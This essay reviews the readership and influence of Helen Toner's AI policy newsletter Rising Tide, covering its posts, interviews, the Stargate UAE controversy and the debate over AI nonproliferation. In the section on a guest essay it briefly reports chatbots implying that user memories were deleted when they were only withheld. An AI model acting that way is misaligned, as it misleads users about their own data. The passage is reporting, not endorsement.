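# The Reception and Influence of Helen Toner's Newsletter Rising Tide

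## What Rising Tide is and how many people read it

Rising Tide is a free newsletter about advanced artificial intelligence. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, launched it on Substack in April 2025 and had published nine posts by mid-2026. Its main subjects are how soon AI might match human abilities, how to keep people from doing catastrophic damage with it, and what sort of policy makes sense while experts still disagree about both. It had a little over 6,000 subscribers as of March 2026. Its influence is harder to judge because Toner was already famous, so some of the attention it gets is attention to her, and because some people who share its conclusions reached them independently.

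Toner comes from Australia and has a first degree in chemical engineering. She was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funded much of the early work on risks from AI, and then spent most of 2018 in Beijing, studying Chinese and learning about the country's AI industry. In 2019 she helped found Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that she now heads. She is best known for her time at OpenAI, where she was one of the directors who fired Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, in November 2023. He returned within days, and she left the board.

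Toner calls the newsletter an experiment. In her About text, which Newsletterly's *Rising Tide* listing reproduces, she says she wants to think in public, share more speculative ideas and write on topics outside CSET's focus on national security. Her rigorous, carefully reviewed work will continue to appear with CSET. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* lists seven measures against AI-assisted hacking and bioweapons, but Toner writes that these are "not actually the right recommendations", since she is not an expert in either field, and offers them as a sketch. This matters when counting citations, because a congressional staffer who wants to cite Toner can more safely cite her CSET report on AI agents, an article in Lawfare or a TED talk than a Substack post.

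### Nine posts

The like and comment counts below date from different times. The earlier counts come from the archive page of Toner's *Rising Tide* (2025) as it stood between the eighth and ninth posts. The later counts date from March 2026 for the first post and from about mid-2026 for the last four posts, whose counts come from Reletter's *Rising Tide* page, a listing for potential advertisers.

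| Date | Post | Claim in one line | Likes / comments, 2025 | Likes / comments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 1, 2025 | "Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short | Even the cautious forecasts now put human-level AI in the 2030s, which ought to alarm people | 121 / 19 | 161 / 21 |
| Apr 3, 2025 | The core challenge of AI alignment is "steerability" | Whether anyone can steer an AI system at all is a separate question from where to steer it | 56 / 10 | – |
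| Apr 5, 2025 | Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse | Dangerous abilities will spread, so society should use the delay to prepare | 78 / 14 | – |
| Apr 23, 2025 | 2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026 | It is an open question how good AI will get at tasks other than math and coding | 98 / 15 | – |
| May 12, 2025 | In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI | Safety policy should leave room for creativity, risk-taking and competition | 57 / 20 | – |
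| Jun 6, 2025 | Building supercomputers for autocrats probably isn't good for democracy, actually | OpenAI's pro-democracy case for its data center project in the United Arab Emirates is spin | 186 / 18 | 193 / 17 |
| Jun 30, 2025 | Unresolved debates about the future of AI | Policy arguments turn on three technical disputes that nobody has settled | 350 / 39 | 374 / 40 |
| Jul 21, 2025 | Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook (guest essay by Miranda Bogen) | Chatbots that remember their users revive the bad incentives of targeted advertising | 58 / 9 | 64 / 9 |
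| Late 2025 | Taking Jaggedness Seriously | AI may stay very uneven, so the order in which abilities arrive matters | – | 182 / 14 |

After the launch week, Toner told readers to expect a post every few weeks, and until July she published one every 18 to 25 days. After a longer gap came the ninth post, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the transcript of a talk she gave in early October at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley. In the post, she attributes the gap to a new role at CSET and says she hopes to publish at least a couple more posts before the end of the year. They had not appeared by mid-2026, when Reletter still counted nine issues. Newsletterly labels the newsletter irregular and inactive, while Reletter lists it as weekly.

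### What the likes are worth

The eight posts in the earlier count had 1,004 likes in total, and "Unresolved debates" had more than a third of them. The median post had 88. The piece on the Emirates also did well, while the other essays got a steady but small response.

The two posts that began as talks, "Unresolved debates" and the jaggedness talk, come first and third in the later counts. "Unresolved debates" is a lightly edited version of a speech at a conference on technical ideas for AI policy. The research group FAR.AI hosts the speech on its site as Toner's *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (2025). The counts are consistent with two explanations. Perhaps the live audience gave these posts a start that the others lacked, or perhaps people prefer a survey of a confusing field to an argument for one side of it.

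Likes are also a poor guide to how much argument a post provoked. The dynamism essay had 57 likes, close to the fewest of any post, but its 20 comments were more than any other post received except "Unresolved debates". Signed-in readers can like a post with one click, but Substack has no dislike button, and an outsider can't tell whether a like came from a Senate aide or an old friend.

Most posts in the table gained few likes after their first months. Likes on "Unresolved debates" rose by about 7 percent, and those on the piece about the Emirates by 4 percent. Likes on the post about timelines (estimates of how long it will take to build very advanced AI) rose by a third, from 121 to 161, even though its second count was taken earlier than theirs. People were evidently still finding the post a year later.

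Teaching may be part of the reason. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, released an audio version of Toner's *"Long" Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short* in a podcast series of its course readings. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, also sent readers to it in *Broad Timelines*, which calls it a "great essay" and relies on it to argue that although experts disagree, they have not ignored the evidence of rapid progress.

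### Subscribers, and the readers a subscriber count leaves out

A saved copy of Rising Tide's first post, dated March 20, 2026, carries Substack's notice of "over 6,000 subscribers" above the text. The copy is in Longterm Wiki's entry *Long Timelines to Advanced AI Have Changed My Mind* (the title is the wiki's, not Toner's). The figure is a minimum and is now out of date. It also counts email addresses, and only Toner can see how many of those subscribers open what she sends.

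Even the most-liked post drew about one like for every 16 subscribers, and the median post drew about one for every 70. Some likes surely came from non-subscribers, so these ratios overstate the share of subscribers who liked a post.

Many people could have read Toner's essays without being counted in these figures. The clearest example is *In Search of a Dynamist Vision for Safe Superhuman AI*, which drew relatively few likes on Substack. AI Frontiers published it the same day under a punchier title, *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), and BlueDot later recorded it for its course series. A student who heard that recording isn't counted here, but is arguably a more valuable audience for a policy writer than a subscriber who skims the email.

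The best evidence of who subscribes is Toner's own guess. Introducing the jaggedness talk, she says that the crowd at The Curve leaned toward expecting very powerful AI quite soon, and she suspects that her wider readership leans toward expecting AI to stay uneven and progress to be slow. If she is right, the newsletter reaches somewhat beyond the AI safety community, even though most of the visible signs of its readers come from inside that community.

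Someone shared the text of Rising Tide's launch essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that has long worried about AI. The post's heading, *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, identified the essay by its author and didn't mention its subject, forecasts of human-level AI.

Recommendations are a little more informative. Substack lets writers recommend other newsletters and shows those recommendations to people as they sign up. A recommendation is an endorsement, but it also raises the subscriber count, since some people add the recommended newsletter with one extra click while signing up for something else. By July 2025 the AI researcher Ruiqi Zhong was recommending Rising Tide alongside the AI Safety Newsletter, Import AI, and a blog by the alignment researcher Jan Leike. That is good company, though it reflects one person's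 taste. Toner herself recommends Second Thoughts, the Substack of the institute that organized the conference, at the end of the jaggedness post.

### The guest essay on personalized AI

The eighth post is the only one that Toner did not write. Its author, Miranda Bogen, runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, and used to work on AI policy at Meta. Toner writes in her introduction that she invited Bogen because of reports that Facebook had identified moments when users felt worthless and sold that information to advertisers, and reports of chatbots driving people to psychosis, divorce and suicide.

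In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, Bogen argues mainly from incentives. AI companies need enormous sums for computing power, so they will look for ways to make money from what they know about users. Even companies that avoid advertising would be tempted to use that knowledge, because language models are much alike, customers can switch easily, and a chatbot that remembers someone's job, health and marriage is harder to leave. Bogen grants that such a product would be useful and says it would make her own life easier.

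She then explains that companies give models memory by enlarging the amount of text a model can consider at once, storing transcripts or summaries of old chats, extracting individual facts about the user, or building profiles that predict what the user wants. Each method needs its own controls, and the controls her team tried were unreliable. Sometimes a system deleted a memory on request. Other times it implied that the memory was gone, but said when questioned that it was only withholding the fact. xAI responded to this problem by instructing its chatbot, Grok, never to confirm to a user that it had forgotten anything.

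Her most original point is about testing. Safety evaluations usually examine a model alone or with its tools. If the danger comes from combining a model with years of one person's private disclosures, testing the model without them will miss it, and outside researchers have no access to them. Bogen has seen researchers lose access before. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying how personalized advertising spread misinformation.

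A reader commented that the result about supposedly deleted memories was not in the CDT brief that the essay draws on, and that an attempt to reproduce it in ChatGPT had failed. One failed attempt on a product that changes constantly doesn't refute Bogen, but it leaves the finding resting on her own team's tests. The argument about incentives doesn't depend on that finding.

Bogen's essay got 58 likes in the earlier count, among the fewest of any post, but it still reached one of the most closely read newsletters on AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Companion Piece* (2025), quotes it at length and mostly accepts its parallel with social media, agreeing that personalization will by default go the same way, "only more so". He also calls this far from his biggest concern, and asks readers to take such descriptions as fact and not as a cue to be frightened. Toner cared enough about the topic to commission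 the essay for Rising Tide, but the ideas and the credit are Bogen's.

### Next to other newsletters

Rising Tide is smaller and comes out less often than the better-known newsletters on AI, and it has a different purpose. Import AI, by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, comes out weekly and analyzes new research. Mowshowitz covers the news in very long posts, often several a week. People read newsletters like these to keep up with AI. Toner's nine posts are too few for that, and nearly all are essays meant to stay relevant longer than a news cycle.

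Rising Tide is closest in form to AI as Normal Technology, formerly AI Snake Oil, in which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world gradually, as earlier technologies did. The magazine Asterisk puts the readership of AI Snake Oil at 50,000, about eight times Toner's subscriber count. "Readers" and "subscribers" may not mean the same thing, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if the definitions differed considerably.

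Likes are harder to compare. The AI Safety Newsletter is a digest from the Center for AI Safety for people with no technical background, with an audio edition on the main podcast apps. Its issue of July 6, 2026, *AISN #76* by Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), had 28 likes on a saved copy of the page, half as many as the least-liked Rising Tide post. The lower count may not mean that fewer people read it, since readers tend to click "like" more readily for a person with an opinion than for a news summary.

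The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic of the AI industry's claims, publishes plenty of opinion. His *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026) answered a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee who had warned on television that humanity might be gone in five years. It got 125 likes and 66 comments on the day it came out, while no Rising Tide post has ever had more than 40 comments. But Marcus was writing about that week's biggest AI story, and Toner's newsletter has mostly not covered such stories. The main exception is her post on OpenAI's plans in the Emirates, which appeared about a month after the company announced the program behind them and became her second most-liked post.

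## Podcasts, press and Toner's work at CSET

Two podcast hosts read Toner's essays and questioned her about them at length. Newspapers and broadcasters sought her out far more often in 2025 and 2026, but mostly on subjects that Rising Tide had never covered. There is little evidence that the newsletter led them to her.

### Three interviews

Nathan Labenz had drafts of the first essays before the newsletter launched. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, recorded before the launch and released in April 2025, he introduces her by her job at CSET and as "author of a new substack called Rising Tide" before mentioning OpenAI. He also uses the newsletter to correct her reputation. He says nobody should be surprised, given the blog's name, that Toner isn't a "decel" (tech slang for someone who wants to slow AI down), and he cites her essay against nonproliferation as an example. Toner says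 she hopes everyone listening will subscribe.

Three essays came up, on timelines, nonproliferation and steerability. By the episode's chapter times, excluding advertisements, they took about 16 minutes of a 77-minute conversation. OpenAI took about 11 and China 9, and a CSET paper on military uses of AI took most of the last 13. The only real news was about OpenAI. Press reports in 2023 had linked Altman's firing to a letter from employees about a research breakthrough known as Q*. Toner called that story "totally false" and said the board knew about the research but never got such a letter. The episode's description mentions this before any of her essays.

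Rob Wiblin's interview for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and has long worried about AI, came out in November 2025. Wiblin introduces Toner as the interim head of CSET and a former OpenAI director. He doesn't mention the newsletter, and the name Rising Tide never comes up in well over two hours, but he had plainly read it. He asks about four of its essays, those on the Emirates, dynamism, nonproliferation and steerability, with phrases like "you wrote recently" and "I read a blog post you wrote". The chapters containing these questions run to about 48 minutes, compared with 37 on China and chips and 10 on OpenAI. The 48 minutes overstates the time spent on the essays, because the chapter on the Emirates begins with a separate debate about renting computing power abroad, and the dynamism essay comes up partway through a longer discussion of who will hold power once AI is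 very advanced.

A listener could learn most of the newsletter's arguments without finding out that it exists. Toner gives its address near the end, when an audience member asks how to keep up with AI, and recommends it for its list of other people's newsletters.

The exchange about steerability shows Toner changing her mind. In her essay, she had objected to the word "alignment", the usual name for the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A person aligns a picture with a wall or a car's wheels with each other, so the word makes people ask what AI should be aligned to. Toner thinks that question is premature because developers can't yet reliably make a system behave as they want. Wiblin had tweeted her proposal to say "steerability" instead, and says it "got quite a bit of play". By the time of the interview, Toner had decided that "steerability" wasn't quite right either.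 Some readers took it to mean that a chatbot will follow a user's lead, for example by playing a role on request, which chatbots already do well. She had meant developers' ability to determine what kind of system they get when they train it, and the word doesn't distinguish between the two. She still prefers it for explaining the problem to newcomers, and never expected it to replace "alignment".

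Jordan Schneider, who covers Chinese technology, gives the newsletter its most prominent mention but hardly draws on it. ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, from the autumn of 2025, describes her in its first sentence as the think tank's new interim director "who substacks at Rising Tide". Neither she nor Schneider names any of its essays. They discuss uneven progress in AI, the subject of a talk she had recently given and an idea she credits to the professor Ethan Mollick. They also talk about parenting and Schneider's failed attempt to fall in love with a chatbot, but most of the conversation is about CSET and China.

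Toner's comments there bear on why a think tank researcher would start a newsletter. She says that audiences increasingly follow individuals rather than institutions, and that CSET was working out how to respond. Some of her colleagues were eager to try, while others, especially those from the intelligence agencies, were strongly averse to going on Twitter. She also gives an example of CSET's influence, but none of Rising Tide's. A government agency choosing between terms such as "generative AI" and "foundation model" for an important policy document told CSET that one of its explainers had directly shaped the decision.

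The newsletter probably didn't get Toner these invitations. She had already been on Wiblin's show in 2019, she and Labenz had talked while she was still on OpenAI's board, and her new job prompted Schneider's interview. She also tells Wiblin that they come from the same social and intellectual circle. But the essays did change the conversation by giving two hosts, who could have spent the whole time on Altman and China, more reason to ask about adaptation buffers.

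### Stargate in the Emirates

Wiblin's episode opens with a clip about the United Arab Emirates, the subject of Toner's most combative essay. In May 2025 OpenAI had announced its first data center project outside the United States under Stargate, its program for building vast computing capacity. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* calls the project the first partnership in OpenAI for Countries, an initiative "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships". The partners were the Abu Dhabi company G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), on the website of the Emirati president, Mohamed bin Zayed, gives a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts for the whole campus. Stargate UAE is the 1-gigawatt first phase, with OpenAI as its main tenant and co-operator, according to an account of a trip to the country from the Foundation for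 American Innovation, a think tank.

Toner published her answer on June 6 with the subtitle "The shameless spin around Stargate UAE". She repeated her case to Wiblin, saying that the Emirates ban political parties, hold mass trials of dissidents and persecute their families, and that some of the migrant workers who keep the economy going are in effect forced laborers. The country scores about 18 out of 100 on Freedom House's index of political rights and civil liberties. The Intercept (2026), in an article on an Abu Dhabi investor in Anthropic, gives the same score and quotes the US State Department on credible reports of disappearances and arbitrary detention.

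Toner considers two ways the project could still be good for democracy. One is that access to AI gives people information and helps them pursue their own goals. She thinks this is true in general, and that offering ChatGPT freely in a country with censorship would help its people, but she sees no sign that the deal includes this. A journalist who had lived in the Emirates asked an OpenAI executive on stage whether ChatGPT would observe the country's limits on speech. As Toner recalls, the executive's answer amounted to "we'll see".

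The other is that American AI is more democratic than Chinese AI, so whatever helps America win is good for democracy. Toner asks what the Emirati government gets. If it gains access to some of the world's best supercomputers, she doesn't see why that is better than China having them. Supporters of such deals say that China would make the same offer if the United States refused. Toner replies that it couldn't, because the reported deal involved hundreds of thousands of next-generation Nvidia chips and Chinese manufacturers were struggling to supply their own country.

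She is less critical of the data center than of the press release. America has the chips but is short of electricity and slow to grant building permits, while the Gulf states have land and energy, so she sees a natural trade. She says there might not be many downsides if the site were fully under US control, like an American military base. She worries more the larger the share of the chips the Emirates would own or could use, and the closer the country's ties to China. G42 used to hold stakes in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Her view of the data center depends on terms that were still unsettled when she spoke. Her objection to the word "democratic" doesn't depend on them, because OpenAI used the word before anyone outside could see who would control what.

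Toner wasn't the first to make that complaint. Tech Policy Press published a critique of OpenAI's talk of "democratic AI" on May 12, more than three weeks before her essay. The Financial Times' *The US government has most to gain from ‘OpenAI for countries’* makes much the same objection and cites the same Freedom House score. Anyone could have reached that objection by comparing OpenAI's announcement with a reference page on the Emirates, so the resemblance is no evidence that she influenced other critics.

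OpenAI does not appear to have answered Toner. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, promoted the project with the line "Infrastructure is destiny" at a forum in Malaysia on May 28, nine days before her essay (Fortune, 2025). In a June policy paper, OpenAI (2025) continued to describe a contest between democratic American AI and autocratic Chinese AI, the framing Toner had attacked.

The closest thing to a reply came from Kwon in WIRED's *'Sovereign AI' Has Become a New Front in the US-China Tech War*. He argued that working with undemocratic governments can help them become more liberal, and called this a bet that "engagement is better than containment". The argument is serious, but it has a poor precedent. Toner had told Labenz that the United States spent decades trying to bring China into the international order, and that China then became more illiberal again under Xi Jinping. Even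 if engagement eventually makes a hereditary monarchy more liberal, a data center built for it now isn't democratic.

A defender could also ask why Toner criticized OpenAI when Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco had signed up too, but OpenAI was the company that presented the project as part of an initiative for democracy. Her history with Altman, which a defender could also raise, is a fair reason to read her carefully, but OpenAI's own announcement is enough to check her main point.

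Physical attack has since become a more pressing danger than the two Toner described to Wiblin, Chinese access and a stronger autocracy. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the Emirates and Bahrain on March 1, 2026, and that a month later a general in Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened the Stargate campus in a video with satellite images of the site.

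CSET covered the Gulf projects separately in an October issue brief, *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), which discusses Stargate UAE alongside deals by Microsoft and Amazon. Toner was running CSET by then but did not write the brief.

### The press and the new job

By August 2026, CSET's staff page had a long list of Toner's press appearances, including the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, TIME, NBC, CNN, Axios and the Associated Press. Her biography on the page lists Foreign Affairs, the Economist and TIME among the places she has written for, but not Rising Tide. None of the one-line summaries of her press appearances mention the newsletter either, and most begin "CSET's Helen Toner". The summaries alone show little about whether reporters used the newsletter, because CSET writes them and naturally describes her as its own. A reporter could have linked to Rising Tide without the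 summary mentioning it.

The subjects of the articles are better evidence. They include visas for Chinese students, AI in human resources departments, Chinese companies copying American models, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. No Rising Tide post is about any of these. Some coverage does overlap with the newsletter, such as a December 2025 TIME article on common misunderstandings about AI, including the idea that progress is stalling. But the list goes back to 2019, and journalists were asking her for comment well before she had a newsletter.

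Fast Company's interview, from about the time she took over, was also about her new role at CSET. Toner's own account of who knows her fits this pattern. She told Wiblin that in Washington she still meets people who know CSET but have never heard of her, while on the West Coast she is more likely to meet people who know her only from the OpenAI board and have no idea how she spends her time. She didn't mention people who know her from Substack.

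When Rising Tide began, Toner was CSET's director of strategy and foundational research grants and had just returned from four and a half months of parental leave. She was interim executive director by September 2025 and still had that title when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on April 22, 2026. By August, CSET's page listed her without the "interim". Eight of the newsletter's nine posts date from before she changed roles, and the ninth is the text of a talk. These dates fit Toner's own explanation that the new job slowed her down.

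The job may also have made some posts harder to write. Toner told Wiblin that CSET should call "balls and strikes", and that people stop listening to an organization if they can guess its conclusion in advance. If the head of CSET accuses OpenAI of shameless spin on her own Substack, readers may reasonably wonder whether the institution agrees, which is less of a concern when a director of strategy does it.

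### The essays and the policy record

Toner testified to a House Judiciary subcommittee in May 2025, five weeks after the newsletter's launch, with recommendations on security and transparency for frontier AI. None of the newsletter's nine posts is about transparency rules, and she had formed her views on them before the launch, when she explained them to Labenz. Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report illegal conduct, she said, but much of what worries employees at AI companies is legal. She thought a law that protected anyone with a "concern" would be too vague for either side to rely on. She preferred to require companies to write a safety and security plan and share it with the government or the public, so that an employee who saw the company depart from its plan would have something specific to report. In September she told Wiblin that transparency was "everyone's favourite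 consensus recommendation".

The essays and CSET's work overlap most closely on AI that helps to build better AI. This is one of the three disputes in "Unresolved debates", which Toner posted on June 30, 2025. CSET held a workshop on the subject in July and published a report in January 2026, which Axios featured in a newsletter. The post appeared only weeks before the workshop, which CSET must already have been planning, so both probably came out of the same work.

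For the workshop, CSET invited people who disagreed about whether automated research would lead to explosive progress, and asked what each side expected to see beforehand. Getting different predictions from the two sides proved surprisingly hard. Toner explained to Wiblin that people who expect limits can take a burst of fast progress to mean that AI will hit those limits sooner, while people who expect an explosion can watch an AI agent fail to click the right button and conclude that progress will jump once someone fixes the interface. Both views are consistent, so neither side has to change its mind much. Toner had written in the post that nobody had settled the dispute, and the workshop gave her a reason to think that new evidence might not settle it soon.

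There is a similar overlap on biological weapons. Toner told Schneider that the debate had focused too narrowly on controlling AI models, and that a CSET toolkit on biological risks had helped policymakers by giving them a wider range of options. She makes a related complaint in her essay against nonproliferation. Government officials are more likely to have seen the toolkit than the essay, since CSET briefs them directly.

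In July 2026 Toner wrote an op-ed for Fortune about AI that companies use internally. She cited an AI-driven cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as evidence of a major blind spot in AI policy. No Rising Tide post covers that subject either. In the spring of 2025, Labenz had been more worried about it than she was. He suggested to her that AI companies might stop releasing their best models and keep advancing rapidly in private, and he proposed letting them build larger models only if they kept releasing what they had. Toner agreed that gradual release was generally a good approach, but she wasn't sure that companies were moving away from it, and she didn't see how anyone could get his rule through Congress.

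## The essay against nonproliferation and the replies to it

Toner introduced the idea of adaptation buffers in the third essay of her launch week, dated April 5, 2025. She was responding to a strategy paper from the previous month by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that terrorists are harder to predict and deter than states, so governments have to limit what terrorists can do. The plan has three parts. Governments would license sales of high-end AI chips and track each resale, and manufacturers could build chips that report their location and shut down in the wrong country. AI companies would protect their models' weights (the trained parameters) from terrorist groups and from employees who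 might leak them. They would also filter dangerous requests and check users' identities before unlocking advanced biology capabilities. The plan borrows from nuclear arms control, treating chips like enriched uranium. The paper stresses that nobody can recall a model's weights after publication. Toner leaves aside the paper's better-known proposal, that rival states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage.

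### Why Toner thinks control will fail

Toner thinks most of the reasoning behind nonproliferation is right. She agrees that AI is getting better at coding and scientific research, that those abilities could make it much easier to attack a power grid or release a novel pathogen, that some people would try, and that nobody can reliably stop them today. But she rejects the conclusion that the only answer is to indefinitely keep models with those abilities from spreading.

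Toner objects that the cost of matching an earlier model's abilities falls quickly, even though training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive. She says a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

A policy's chance of success therefore depends on its target. A government that wants to watch the most advanced models has what Toner calls a frontier target. It can look for the few organizations with enormous clusters, and it can keep doing so as the technology advances. A government that wants to stop novices from getting help with smallpox has a fixed-capability target, because the danger begins at one level of ability. Reaching that level takes fewer chips every year. Export controls can limit how many players build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop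 someone from assembling eight in a basement.

Toner also uses the nuclear comparison to argue against nonproliferation. She imagines a bomb that needs less uranium every year, at a lower level of enrichment. At first, inspectors could watch a few specialized plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective.

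Many supporters of open-source AI argue only that control will fail. Toner criticizes them for stopping there, because that argument does nothing to reduce the threat of bioweapons. She would use the time before a capability spreads to prepare for it. For hacking, that means training the people who run critical infrastructure, getting defensive tools built with the best models into widely used software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment, and watching for outbreaks.

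Toner suggested two ways to lengthen the buffer. One was to delay the spread of a capability, and she approved of the existing pattern, in which companies kept new frontier models private and open equivalents followed months or years later. The other was to anticipate the capability sooner. AI companies had started testing how much their models helped people make bioweapons, and OpenAI had reported that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. She thought the buffer for that capability had already begun.

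### What the argument leaves out

Toner doesn't promise that any of this will work. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic upheaval and a geopolitical crisis, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Even a single threat could develop faster than the defenses if someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

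She also excludes AI takeover, because she is much less confident that adaptation would help against it. People have long experience with new technologies giving power to bad actors and have usually adapted, but they have no experience with machines smarter than themselves.

This exclusion matters because Toner suspects that takeover is what many advocates of nonproliferation really fear. When she presses them, they often turn out to expect very fast progress and to want open releases delayed by a year or two, which is close to her own position. She thinks they talk about terrorism because it sounds like a more respectable worry than rogue superintelligence, which makes them seem to demand permanent, invasive controls. She names nobody, so outsiders can't check how common this is. She doesn't accuse Hendrycks and his co-authors of hiding their real concern, since they state plainly that their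 nonproliferation plan is about malicious actors.

### The replies

One commenter on the post feared that attack is too much easier than defense, citing a security expert's talks on how easily an intruder could drive a truck of barrels up to a water treatment plant at night and get in without tripping an alarm. Another suggested instead that if society is already this exposed and such attacks hardly ever happen, perhaps they are limited by how few people want to carry them out. The first commenter agreed, but didn't know what followed from it. Little follows from it, because nonproliferation is aimed at those few people, and AI could make each of them far more dangerous.

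Hendrycks and colleagues give better reasons for the same fear. An engineered virus copies itself while researchers are still working on a vaccine, and operators of critical infrastructure may leave software unpatched for years or decades. They conclude that technologies favoring defenders should spread freely, but those favoring catastrophic attacks should not.

Toner partly agrees. In her interview on The Cognitive Revolution, she called it naive to assume that everything will be fine because AI will help defenders more than attackers. A teenager can use a new model as soon as it comes out, she said, while thousands of American infrastructure providers have to work through old code and complicated systems. She expects a "dangerous transition period" even if defense wins in the end, but thinks people will respond better to a temporary danger than to a permanent one.

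Labenz, the host, had hoped for a technical fix. He suggested that developers might make a model forget dangerous knowledge before publishing it, or build it from specialized components and hold a couple of them back. He also wondered whether authorities should impose a buffer, since the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to be shortening the natural one. Toner answered that technical fixes are a small part of the response. Much of the work against bioterrorism, such as the FBI's efforts to detect plots early, has nothing to do with AI. In cybersecurity, she cares less about how well the most advanced model can defend a network than about getting usable tools to the people who run water plants. She didn't address the idea of an imposed buffer.

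Labenz's most damaging remark, made in passing, was that the world had done very little after the last pandemic to prepare for the next one, which did not bode well. Toner replied, "Indeed." Her plan relies on governments to do under a deadline what they failed to do in the years after Covid. A commenter on the post made a similar complaint, that new vaccines won't help much if the public refuses them and the health officials in charge don't believe in them.

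Another reader asked why not slow AI development instead, to give society time to adapt, and suspected that a world that let powerful models spread might never be able to reverse course. The essay has no direct answer. Slowing frontier development would give defenders more time before a dangerous capability exists anywhere, but Toner considers only how to forecast better and how to use and extend the time after one exists.

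One reader thought that terrorism was the wrong worry and that the real threats were companies that profit from personal data and a government free to decide who counts as a terrorist. The worry about government supports Toner, because a government that can inspect everyone's computers to keep AI from terrorists gains a great deal of power over anyone it calls a terrorist. Another reader called the whole discussion silly, arguing that sufficiently strong AI will kill everyone, a risk Toner had explicitly set aside.

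Several readers liked the essay, and one called it among the best policy posts in the field. A commenter who works on biosecurity also liked it, but found the phrase "adaptation buffer" hard to remember.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't appear to have replied. They posted a revised version of their paper nine days after Toner's essay, which left little time to respond. The paper's bibliography includes a CSET report on immigration but nothing by Toner. The acknowledgments thank Labenz, so he was questioning Toner about a paper he had helped with, though neither of them mentioned his help in that part of the interview.

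Advocates have kept proposing nonproliferation, sometimes for a different purpose. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how countries could check compliance with an agreement to limit research on advanced AI. As a second line of defense, it proposes stopping the spread of models that could automate the forbidden research. Toner's case for adaptation doesn't apply here, because the concern isn't terrorists. But her point that a fixed capability gets cheaper over time still applies, because the ability to automate today's research is a fixed capability. The proposal is partly protected against this because it also relies on monitoring chips, and a violator would usually need unmonitored chips as well as a capable model.

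### Citation and convergence

Apart from the podcasts, searches of the web and of research papers find no outside work that refers to the essay, though they could miss an entry in a long bibliography. Many other people have reached similar conclusions, some of them before the essay was published.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), published eleven months before Toner's essay, argued that controlling which AI systems get built and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. It urged governments to work on adaptation as well, meaning anything that reduces the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. Toner's fixed-capability target is nearly the same idea, but she adds a deadline, which gives a reason to care about forecasting.

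Her point about cost also has a precedent. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, who wrote that nobody can control a technology that gets "more than a hundred times cheaper to do in half a decade". The paper uses the nuclear bomb as its main metaphor but acknowledges that the comparison suits vast, centralized AI projects better than cheap, widely held models.

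Researchers who wanted a source on adaptation could therefore cite an academic paper, and at least one group did. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), which is about measuring how well a society could cope with advanced AI, takes an example about hacking from Bernardi and colleagues.

By 2026, resilience was a common theme in writing on AI policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes resilience measures that make a shock less likely or less severe from those that keep essential systems running during one. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the think tank RAND, Jackson (2026) presents resilience as a competitive advantage because accidents and misuse reduce what a country gains from AI. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) comes closer to Toner when it describes a "narrow window" in which societies can prepare for open-weight models,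 which anyone can download and modify, while the threats are still limited. However, it insists that preparation must not replace efforts to govern the models themselves.

Kapoor and Narayanan, who write AI as Normal Technology, make the most detailed case on Toner's side in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them that AI would change the labor market slowly but thought its dangers justified extraordinary government action. They reply that AI lacks the physical bottleneck that enriched uranium provided for nuclear nonproliferation. Rivals can match frontier models within months, so a government serious about stopping the spread would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable models. They also call nonproliferation brittle. If it is the main defense, one breakthrough that makes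 training cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be worse in a society that hadn't prepared.

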